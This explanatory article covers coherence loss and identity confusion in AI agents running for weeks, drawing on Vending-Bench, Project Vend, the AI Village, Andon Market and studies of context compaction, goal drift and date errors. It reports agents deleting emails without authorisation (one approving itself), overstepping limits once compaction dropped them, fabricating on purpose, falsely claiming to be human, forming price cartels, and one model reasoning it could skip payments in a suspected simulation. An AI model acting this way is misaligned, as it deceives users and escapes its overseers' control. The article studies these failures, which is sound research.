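# Loss of coherence and identity confusion in AI agents that run for weeks

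## What does it mean for an agent to run for weeks, and to lose coherence?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop and that acts through tools such as email, web search or payments. Most agents work on one job for minutes or hours and then stop. Since early 2025, a handful of companies and research groups have run agents for much longer, often to manage small businesses, to see whether a model that handles each small task well can also handle a few thousand in a row. The results were mixed. Some agents lost track of rules they had written themselves, reported meetings with people who did not exist, claimed to be human, or abandoned a business that was still operating and wrote notices of its death. A few later resumed work without help.

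The ability these agents lacked is called long-term coherence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tried to test it separately from skill. Models already did very well on short, hard questions, yet nobody could employ one as a remote colleague, and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman had guessed that the reason was a lack of long-term coherence. Backlund and Petersson therefore gave models a long job made of easy steps, running a simulated vending machine. When an agent fails at such a job, lack of skill at any one step is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one, since in some runs the weaker models could not even place an order.

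### How a long run works

A language model keeps nothing between calls. In each call, the same fixed model receives a text and produces a continuation. An agent can act on Thursday on something from Monday only if Monday's text, or some trace of it, is included in the new call. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts it there. It builds the text for each call, stores the agent's memory, runs the tools and prompts the model to continue. The text that a model can read in one call is its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and four tokens make roughly three English words. The model cannot use anything outside the window unless something fetches it back.

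Vending-Bench uses about the simplest harness possible. The harness sends the model its instructions and recent history, and the model answers, usually with a request to use a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. If the answer contains no tool request, the harness inserts the same message each time, telling the model to continue its mission. A run, meaning the agent's continuous operation from start to stop, lasts at most 2,000 messages.

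The history eventually outgrows the context window, and a harness can handle this in several ways. It can cut text purely by age, as Vending-Bench does by passing on only the last 30,000 tokens (about 22,000 words). It can also compact the history, which means replacing older parts with a shorter summary. The summary keeps the gist in new words, but the model can't compare it with the original unless the harness has kept a copy that the model can access.

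Most long-running agents also write notes for their own later use. Vending-Bench gives the agent three places to keep them: a scratchpad, a store that returns an entry by its exact label, and a database that finds entries similar in meaning to a query. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated towns, divides memory differently. Its software automatically keeps a timestamped record of events and dialogue, the agent writes a diary of periodic self-summaries, and a third store holds the agent's history with every other agent, including trust and conflict. Such memory only partly overcomes the limit of the window, because the agent must still retrieve the right entry at the right moment, which requires some hint in its current window that the entry exists.

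### One order, from email to shelf

In its best Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each, $117 in all. Such an order passes through the loop as follows, and information can disappear or change at every step.

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and for wholesalers near its address. The results enter the history as text. If the agent does not copy an email address into its notes, the address lasts only as long as that stretch of history stays in the window.
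2. The agent writes to a wholesaler and asks what it sells. A reply comes on the next simulated day. Another language model, GPT-4o, composes it from web data about the real firm, so an error in the reply enters the agent's history looking exactly like a fact.
3. The agent orders by email and gives product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the charge. It has to reproduce all of these from its window or its notes. A model without the right detail can still produce a plausible one. The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an experiment with a real office shop, for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.
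4. A confirmation arrives with an expected delivery date. Backlund and Petersson found the typical failure of their benchmark here: the agent treats the goods as present on the morning of that date, although they may come later in the day.
5. Days pass. Each adds sales figures, emails and tool results, and older text moves towards the edge of the window. In a harness that compacts, the order might survive as one line of a summary, with the quantity intact and the word "expected" gone.
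6. An email announces that the goods are in storage. The agent sends written instructions to a sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a human worker, to put them in the machine. To find out in detail what the sub-agent did, the main agent has to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked; the other models generally did not.
7. The agent sets a price, collects the cash and perhaps makes a note. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never retrieved one, although Backlund and Petersson allow that the writing itself may have helped its reasoning.

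These weak points matter at different times. For most of the nine models in the benchmark, the context window took one to two simulated months to fill, whereas a delivery takes a few days. When an agent misjudged a late delivery, the whole correspondence about it was therefore normally still in the window, and the error must lie in how the model used the text. The cut at the edge of the window can remove older material, such as a supplier's terms from the first week.

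### Coherence, and six ways of losing it

An agent is coherent when its actions and statements agree with its task, its earlier commitments and the facts over the whole run. The agent in Project Vend lost coherence when it announced that it would abolish discount codes and then went against its own decision by offering them again within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, but that was poor judgement, which alone does not break coherence. Misconduct can be coherent too. Petersson (2026), in the talk *Vending-Bench*, describes agents in later versions of the simulation that formed price cartels with their competitors, which was consistent with their goal of making money.

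"The facts" here should include only those the agent has some way of learning. In Project Vend, the experimenters told the agent that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, a workplace chat service, and they did not reveal that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. A false statement should count against an agent when its context window, its notes or one of its tools could have corrected it.

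The failures fall into six kinds:

- Forgetting. The agent acts as if an earlier commitment or decision did not exist. Luna, the agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, lost its own attendance policy, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.
- Temporal error. The agent gets a date, a sequence of events or a stretch of elapsed time wrong, as with the delivery date above.
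- Confabulation. The agent states an invented event, person or detail as remembered fact, with no sign of intent to deceive. OpenAI's model o3 told other agents about a list of 93 contacts that had never existed, as the organisers of the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, reported.
- False claims to be human. The agent in Project Vend promised to deliver goods in person, in a blazer and tie.
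- Persona drift. The persona is the character that a model presents: its voice, its values and what it says it is. Drift is a gradual change of persona during a run without an instruction to change. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines, describes language that seemed to grow more grandiose the longer models interacted with themselves and each other.
- Breakdown. The agent stops pursuing its task in any workable way. In one Vending-Bench run Claude 3.5 Sonnet pronounced the business dead and refused to go on. A return to workable behaviour after a breakdown, unaided or after outside input, is a recovery.

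These names describe what an observer sees, and one failure often leads to another. Many of the breakdowns in Vending-Bench began as a temporal error about a delivery, so counting the error and the breakdown separately would count the same incident twice.

Confabulation is the hardest of these categories to distinguish from the others. An agent may tell a customer something false about an order because the correct information no longer fits in its context window, or because it did not use the tool that would have checked the claim. It may also be lying. The customer sees the same sentence in every case, and Andon Labs concede that deception is hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness. To try to separate them, the organisers of the AI Village went through 109,000 summaries of their agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and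 then did so. Those 64 cases are deception, and false claims without a recorded intent to fabricate count as confabulation, although a summary of a model's reasoning may omit some of what shaped its answer.

### The experiments

Most of the field evidence comes from six experiments. In Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it cannot pay for ten days in a row. Software simulates the suppliers and customers. The human baseline comes from one person who did the job for five hours.

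Project Vend tried the same idea in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop consisting of a small refrigerator and some baskets of goods. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, whose employees restocked the shop on request. The customers were Anthropic staff, many of whom tried to make the agent misbehave.

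The AI Village, a project of the British non-profit AI Digest, gives each agent a computer, internet access, a place in a shared group chat and a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks. It began with four agents. People could talk to them in the chat until the organisers closed it to humans in the project's first months, partway through a contest to sell merchandise.

Andon Labs' radio project, Andon FM, has four stations, one each for a Claude, a Gemini, a GPT and a Grok model. The models choose what to broadcast, answer listeners and try to earn money. Emergence World, by contrast, is a laboratory comparison in which Akkil and colleagues started five towns with identical roles and rules and varied only the model behind the inhabitants. The inhabitants could vote on laws and remove one another.

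Luna's shop is the largest of the commercial trials. Andon Labs gave the agent $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). The name "Luna" covers more than one model instance, because Andon Labs builds its businesses from a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics, Fortune (2026) reported. The German retail trade site etailment reported in *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) that other software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company's staff, who have stepped in several times, partly over labour law.

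| Experiment | Dates and status | Models | Length | Runs | Memory design | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, by Backlund and Petersson | Published February 2025; finished | Nine, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o | At most 2,000 messages; up to 222 simulated days | Five per model | Last 30,000 tokens of history; three stores for notes | None during a run |
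| Project Vend, phase one, by Anthropic | Spring 2025; finished | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month | One | Limited window; tools for notes | Staff restock the shop and play the wholesaler; employees are customers |
| AI Village | Since April 2025; running in June 2026 | 19 by December 2025, from several companies | Months, at 2 to 5 hours a day | One lasting instance per model | A persistent memory for each agent | Visitors in the chat at first; organisers set goals and sometimes intervene |
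| Andon FM, as Petersson presents it | Since December 2025; on air in June 2026 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Months | One per station | Operating history carries over | Listeners write in and request songs |
| Emergence World, by Akkil and colleagues | Published May 2026; finished | One town each for GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6; a fifth with a mixture | 15 real days | One per town, five towns | Event record, diary, relationship store | None in the towns' government; live news and weather |
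| Andon Market, as News Anyway and Petersson describe it | Since April 2026; open in September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in turn | Months | One | Stored records that the agent can search | Employees in the shop; supervision by Andon Labs |

Three of the six are over, though Andon Labs still tests new models in Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year. Shaastra, an Indian science magazine, reported that the AI Village had 15 agents and had run for 435 days. An agent there counted 31 December 2025 as day 274, so day 435 was in June 2026. Petersson's listener figures for Andon FM run to 22 June. Luna's shop was still trading in mid-September, with a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment. Emergence World lasted 15 days, but the population that ran on Grok died out within four, Fortune (2026) reported.

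### Simulated days, calendar weeks and single episodes

"Months" means something different in almost every row of that table. In Vending-Bench, o3-mini's 222 simulated days took between five and ten hours of real time. The simulated clock advances only when the agent uses a tool, by five minutes to five hours depending on the tool, or when the agent chooses to wait for the next morning. If the agent stops using tools, the date stops advancing, so the number of messages per simulated day can vary widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run had 1,076 messages over about 18 simulated days, or about 60 a day, while o3-mini's 222-day run averaged about nine a day.

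The AI Village's agents were idle for most of its first nine months. They worked two hours every weekday at first and four to five hours a day by the end of 2025. If the weekday schedule held throughout, they ran for roughly 600 hours in total, or 25 days of continuous operation.

A model does not experience the hours between calls. Text builds up over a run, and a busy afternoon in a simulation can produce more of it than a quiet week in a shop. For questions about memory, the number of messages or tokens is therefore a better measure of a run's length than the number of days. Weeks of real operation also bring events that a simulation lacks. Customers make odd requests, and operators change the software or carry out a model swap, which means replacing the model behind a running agent while keeping its history and notes. Luna ran on at least four models between spring and July 2026, so its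 behavior over those months did not all come from one model.

The other distinction is between a measured rate and a reported episode. Of the six, only Vending-Bench comes close to measuring a rate, and its sample is small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs. The two failures give a rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the published average and worst run are identical, at $273.70 and 118 units sold. Five separate runs would be very unlikely to produce that match, so this model's figures may come from fewer runs.

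The remaining experiments had one run per model or per condition. Claudius's claim to be a person shows that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could make such a claim in that setting. Nobody knows whether it would have done so in one month out of two or one out of a hundred, and Anthropic could not say what triggered it. The AI Village's organisers call their findings existence proofs and also note that each model has only one instance, with one accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro had filled its notes with reports of broken interfaces and came to expect more of them, and a fresh copy might have behaved differently. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the Village to a field site, which seems about right. Most of these accounts also come from the people who ran the experiments, and press reports often repeat them. For example, the stories about Luna's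 lost policy go back to a single post by Andon Labs.

Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem". Simulations can be repeated, but models sometimes notice they are in one and behave differently. In one simulation, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. To address this, Andon Labs copies a real agent's history up to a chosen moment and runs many simulated continuations from there. The company tried this after its Gemini station had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 replays, a model that never played the song could still have a true rate of around one in ten. The method also suits a single decision much better than a slow change, because replaying a persona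 shift that took four months would require four months of history.

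## Why do agents forget commitments and earlier decisions?

During Project Vend, an employee asked the agent, Claudius, why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it dropped the decision within days. Anthropic counts this among the mistakes Claudius did not reliably learn from, but does not say whether the agent had written the decision down.

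Besides losing its attendance policy, Luna reportedly left a day unstaffed and kept ordering candles, but those two errors may not have been memory failures. Luna may never have checked the rota, and a purchasing sub-agent may have reordered candles without ever seeing the earlier orders. We would need the logs to tell whether forgetting caused either error.

Backlund and Petersson list forgotten orders among the failures in Vending-Bench runs, but in the excerpts they discuss in detail, the agents remembered their orders and misjudged whether the goods had arrived. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was still demanding a refund of $272.50 from its supplier after 77 days of fees. A better example of forgetting comes from the most profitable Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, in which the agent ordered new products when the machine ran low, even though goods it had already bought were in storage.

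### Four causes that look alike from outside

An agent can break a commitment for at least four reasons, and its logs would look different in each case.

- The agent never wrote the commitment down. It lasted only until the text containing it left the context window.
- The agent wrote it down and never read the note. The commitment is in the notes, but the agent did not retrieve it before acting against it.
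- Compaction removed it. The full history contains the commitment and the summary does not.
- The commitment was in view, and something newer outweighed it. The text the model received when it broke the commitment also included the commitment.

Any of these causes could explain the relapse into offering discount codes. Anthropic calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this phase of the project, which would fit the first three. It also speculates that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. That willingness would cause the same relapse even in an agent with perfect recall.

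### Notes that agents do not write or do not read

Vending-Bench is useful for studying notes because its harness never compacts the context, so the agent has only its notes and tools to rely on once text leaves the window. The human baseline participant used the scratchpad to record suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which are needed to place an order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries but did not read them.

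An unread note causes trouble only when the agent's history from the time it wrote the note leaves the context window, because until then the note's text is also in that history. The goods in storage are a related case, since the agent could have used a tool to check its stock at any time. That mistake can't have been ruinous, because this run still ended with the highest net worth.

Falling activity is harder to interpret, because it may have causes other than agents gradually forgetting their jobs. Daily tool use declined over the simulation for all four of the main models, and Backlund and Petersson saw a marked drop after about 120 simulated days. For the two best models, they attribute most of the decline to averaging, because fewer runs were still going on the later days. The cap of 2,000 messages also distorts the curve. A run can pass day 120 only if it averages fewer than 17 messages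 a day, so the data after that day include no run that was busy throughout.

Some of the decline is real. o3-mini spent long periods waiting for the next day without restocking or writing to suppliers, and its net worth fell around day 150. In its worst run, it repeatedly said it would use the tool for moving to the next day but never called it, for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Its messages still stated the correct next step, so it had not forgotten what to do. GPT-4o mini also tended to wait when the experimenters removed the daily fee, and it sold no more than before. Inactivity can therefore come from a lack of pressure as well as from a lack of memory.

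### What compaction leaves out

In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Business Insider described as Meta's AI alignment director, posted on X that she had told her agent to confirm before acting and had then watched it quickly delete her inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and reportedly began deleting after the large inbox triggered a compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite her post and the Business Insider article as reports of the incident. They tested whether compaction can cause such behaviour but did not verify what happened in Yue's inbox.

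Their test used a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent, running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was instructed to review the whole mailbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, and a script then prompted the agent to carry on. No message authorised a deletion. The experimenters produced 20 such histories and continued each with five different phrases, for 100 sessions in total.

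No agent deleted anything before the compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 sessions share 20 summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. No comparison group continued with the full history, so some deletions might have happened simply because the agents were further along in the task.

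Wang and colleagues reran the sessions with the same summaries but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and deletions fell to 13 in 100. Losing the instruction therefore explains a good part of the problem. The 13 agents that still made deletions had the instruction in their context. One of them wrote its own approval and deleted an email, and another asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

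The inbox test involved one rule and one model. Wang and colleagues tested more broadly, with 15 standing instructions, such as to write all numbers as words or never to save the user's phone number. They inserted each instruction into 150 long histories: 50 of ordinary chat, 50 of agents using tools and 50 of agents doing research. They then shortened the histories with several compaction methods, and a separate model judged whether the instruction was still there. On average, it survived in 17% of cases. Given two possible answers, a model working from the summary chose the one that followed the instruction about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the instruction was placed right after the summary, the model chose that answer 94% to 98% of the time.

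The summaries may lose instructions because they don't grow with the history. They ran to a few hundred tokens whether the original had 10,000 or 100,000. Retention reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens of agent history and fell as the histories grew. It also depended on where the instructions appeared. In one set of 100,000-token agent histories, the best open-model method kept 36% of the instructions from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. This is a problem for agents that run for weeks, because people tend to set the ground rules at the start.

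These figures probably overstate the practical damage. The chat histories were stitched together from more than a hundred separate conversations each, and a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as out of date. Wang and colleagues also looked at 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, yet the model still chose the compliant answer in 80% to 86% of cases. An agent often complies even when the rule has been lost, perhaps because its earlier work already follows that rule.

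*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compacting an agent's history does harm in itself or only when it omits the limits on what the agent may do. Agents never overstepped their authority when they had the full history or a compacted version that kept those limits. When the compacted version left the limits out, agents overstepped in 87% of cases. The researchers omitted the limits deliberately, so this figure doesn't measure how often compaction omits them.

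Agents lose rules more easily than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the history is lost once the summary omits it. Similarly, a shop agent can look up its balance and stock at any time, but a decision to stop giving discounts is recorded only in the history unless the agent makes a note or changes the checkout system. Most of this research also concerns instructions from users, whereas Claudius made its decision itself. Wang and colleagues propose a separate register of constraints as a remedy, but it reads only the user's messages and could have missed that decision.

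Compaction can also keep a fact but change its status. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes tasks that an agent had completed with its full history and has the agent continue from a compacted history instead. With the best compaction model, agents completed 68.5% of the tasks. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since an agent that completed a task once could fail on a second attempt even with its full history. The agents' errors included treating unfinished work as finished, losing track of a resource they had already located, and reopening an option they had already ruled out. The last error closely resembles the return of the discount codes, although nobody has shown that compaction caused that.

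### Small losses over many compactions

An agent that runs for weeks may go through dozens of compactions. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of dropping a given commitment. The commitment would then have about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of surviving 60 compactions, which is two a day for a month. About half of the commitments would be lost after 34 compactions.

This calculation assumes that every commitment faces the same risk at each compaction, regardless of how many it has already survived. In practice, some commitments are more likely to be lost than others. Suppose half of them are so prominent that no summary drops them, and the other half face a 4% risk at each compaction. The average risk at the first compaction is still 2%, but 54% of the commitments survive all 60.

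The available measurements show much higher losses per round. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of standing instructions for agents from public software repositories. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact them with the command built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model was asked to cut the length by half and explicitly told to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds 10%. If every round had removed rules at the first round's rate, about 4% would have been left. The rules that survived the first round therefore had a higher survival rate afterwards, roughly 66% per round, which is consistent with some rules being more likely to survive compaction than others.

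The wording of a rule may affect whether it survives summarisation. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to sort rules from other text, it recognised all the rules phrased as commands, but only 62% of those phrased as statements of fact, such as a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A summariser that mistakes such a rule for background information may drop it.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut each summary to the permitted length before scoring it, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost even if the model had kept it. Their results table reports that 45% to 53% of rules survived one round across the four language models, but their discussion of limitations gives 19% to 42%. The automatic scoring also missed some losses. Human annotators judged that 28% of a sample of rules scored as preserved had been weakened,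 mostly in the most heavily compressed summaries, which kept the key words but dropped a qualifier. An agent that can reread its instruction file would not lose the rules in this way.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that errors in an agent's task should grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions if the summaries are irreversible, and stay flat if the agent can get the original back. In the simple model above, losses slow down instead, because each round has fewer commitments left to lose. For errors to accelerate, later compactions would have to do more damage than earlier ones, for instance because the agent acts on a faulty summary and the next summary records the result. The paper says that no existing benchmark can test the prediction.

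### Commitments that the agent can still see

Better memory would not have helped the 13 agents that deleted emails, because the instruction was still in view. Researchers study this problem directly in experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. The goal stays in the agent's instructions throughout these experiments, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the drift.

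Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News articles and emails then pushed for the opposite goal without ordering the agent to change. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how much less of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its goal than the same model did without pressure. Agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those with the emissions goal between 0.25 and 0.37. When the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal, drift fell significantly for every model. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a fair reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to make profits might well listen to investors who object to pollution.

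In a harder version of the test, the agent had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions, much like a change of policy in a shop. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch back, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 trading quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling shares left over from the old policy than at no longer buying new ones.

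To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the distance between the instruction and the decision was not the main problem. When they instead replaced the agent's replies in that phase with nonsense sentences, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

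In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure and with a very explicit instruction, these models showed practically no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. The newer models were much less robust when they took over a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

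A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to prescribe lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The strength of these effects depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most models recovered well from a bad history. The main takeover test used only one GPT-4o mini history, and a different one might have given other results.

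The takeover resembles a model swap. Luna's shop has changed models several times, and each new model may have inherited a history in which its predecessor broke the shop's rules.

While designing their experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when a message presented departing from the goal as a way to help someone, such as a pension fund, and less well when it made a blunt demand. This smaller observation is the most relevant to Claudius, whose customers also asked for help, in the form of discounts. Their Slack messages got them codes, lower prices and a few free items, including a tungsten cube. Under that kind of pressure, an agent could have had its decision to end discounts in its context and still have offered the next code.

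## Why do agents lose track of dates and elapsed time?

An agent can get the time wrong even when every relevant message is in its context window. The model doesn't run between calls, so it can't tell a three-week pause from a three-second one unless the harness supplies the time or the agent looks it up with a tool.

A model can't time its own work either. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home graphics card. The model has no access to these differences while it writes. Its training data contain plenty about how long such jobs take people, but that is a poor guide to how long they take a machine.

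The training data also end at a fixed date, and people use the model for months or years afterwards. If nothing in the context window gives the current date, the model has to guess, and some models guess a date close to the end of their training data.

### The delivery that was due today

In the typical Vending-Bench failure, the agent treats an order as already delivered on the morning of its expected delivery date. It tells its sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reports an error because the storage is still empty.

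Assuming the goods had arrived was a small mistake. The error message should have corrected it, since missing stock on the morning of a delivery usually means the delivery hasn't come yet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead kept believing the goods were there and blamed a system failure. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods came, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have waited for the email announcing the goods or checked the stock again later.

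The simulated clock may have made elapsed time harder to judge, because an agent that retries with quick tools can collect several errors before the delivery is late. Those errors could look like a long outage in the agent's history.

In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually worked out what had happened when it noticed that an email it had already read was dated later than its own attempt to restock. The agent had access to both dates for some time before comparing them.

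In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a second mistake about time. It thought it would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten days of unpaid fees. Under the rule it had imagined, it had less than 24 hours left, although by its own count it had $476, enough to pay the $2 daily fee for another 238 days. It therefore took a late delivery to be the end of the business and began sending closure notices.

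### Models that do not accept the current date

Some models reject the date even when someone tells them what it is. Most documented cases involve Google's Gemini models, and nearly all come from individual users, so they don't show how often this happens or whether other models do it less.

In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how the model attributed correct dates from 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user challenged it, the model apologised at once and conceded the point, but still said that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

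Gemini 3 had a longer argument in November 2025 with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to it. Its main training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look up current information, and then apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as reporting "a massive case of temporal shock". Some suspicion is reasonable when a model can't check what users tell it, since users do test it with false claims. But a model should also expect people to use it after its training data end, so the current date is most likely somewhat later than those data.

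Models with internet access sometimes still doubted the date. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, collects examples in which Gemini 3 Pro had the correct date and search results from that month. In its reasoning, it treated the news as satire, a simulated scenario or a test of how it handled information from the future. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case in which the model was editing a factual newsletter and decided to treat the year 2025 as fiction.

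The same model had the date right in the AI Village but reasoned that it was 31 December 2025 "in this simulation". The Village is not a simulation, and its agents send emails to real people. A clock can't correct this mistake, because the agent already accepts the date but thinks it is a simulated one. In a long run, the error could matter more than a wrong year if it led an agent to skip real payments, as Claude Fable 5 considered doing with simulated ones.

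### What agents do with a timestamp

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that information has gone stale. The researchers wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The agent can answer from the earlier result or check again. Three hours is a long time for a live auction price, but an airline's baggage rules may hold for months. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges were confident.

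The score averages two success rates, one for when people wanted a fresh check and one for when they didn't, so guessing gives 50%. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with a timestamp on every message. Most models checked more often once they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a check.

The Qwen3 models may lose track of time because they rarely reason about it. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word to do with time. Models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the researchers held the elapsed time roughly constant, so they may have been using the number of messages as a stand-in for time. If the Vending-Bench agents did the same, they would have treated a burst of failed restocking attempts as a long delay, but nobody has tested this.

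Cheng and colleagues then tried several remedies. Adding a line telling the model to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but most other models very little. Training worked much better. Five small open models trained on pairs of better and worse choices in 50 scenarios improved greatly on 26 unseen scenarios. All the scenarios came from the same synthetic dataset, so the gains might be smaller in a real shop.

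### Knowing that the date has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure closer to the delivery error. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and saves notes on fasting and documents. On 5 June, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. A good answer treats the appointment as past but doesn't assume that the user attended.

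Four of the five models answered plain questions about dates almost perfectly and checked the clock in 105 of 112 conversations after the event. Yet even when agents had checked the clock, they still treated the event as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. In 116 of 346 answers where the agent had the current date and its reasoning was visible, the agent stated in its reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare.

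Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, produced 111 of those 116 answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later version of the first, produced none, so the problem is not inherent to language models. The cases were synthetic and in Chinese, and another language model scored the answers, though a second scoring model agreed with it most of the time.

The saved notes probably contributed to the errors. They included the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and continue preparing the next day, and some answers repeated this almost word for word a month later. Su and colleagues suggest that the model interprets words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" relative to the day it reads them. An agent that writes "delivery tomorrow" in its own notes could mislead itself in the same way, but a calendar date would refer to the same day whenever the agent read it.

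A benchmark can miss this failure if it gives credit for awareness of time in either the reasoning or the reply. According to Su and colleagues, TIMEBench, a set of 77 dialogues introduced in *TIME* (2026), is scored this way. Many of the 116 answers would probably have passed by that standard.

How the agent received the date made a large difference. In matched comparisons, putting the current date in the user's request cut the number of answers that treated the event as upcoming from 71 to 28 out of 118. When the harness also compared the dates and stated that the event's date had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 out of 123. Cheng and colleagues had found almost no benefit from stating the elapsed time. Telling a model that an event's date has passed leaves it much less to work out than telling it that two hours have passed, when it must still decide whether a price or a booking has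 changed.

With the date comparison supplied, however, 54% of answers contained wording associated with the event having taken place, although the records contained no evidence that it had. The count comes from a word search that also picks up hedged phrases, so the true rate of false assumptions is lower. The vending agents made the same mistake when they treated a delivery date as proof that the goods had arrived. A message that the delivery date had come might have encouraged them to restock too early. They needed to be told that the goods were still in transit.

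### Reminders, and acting at the right moment

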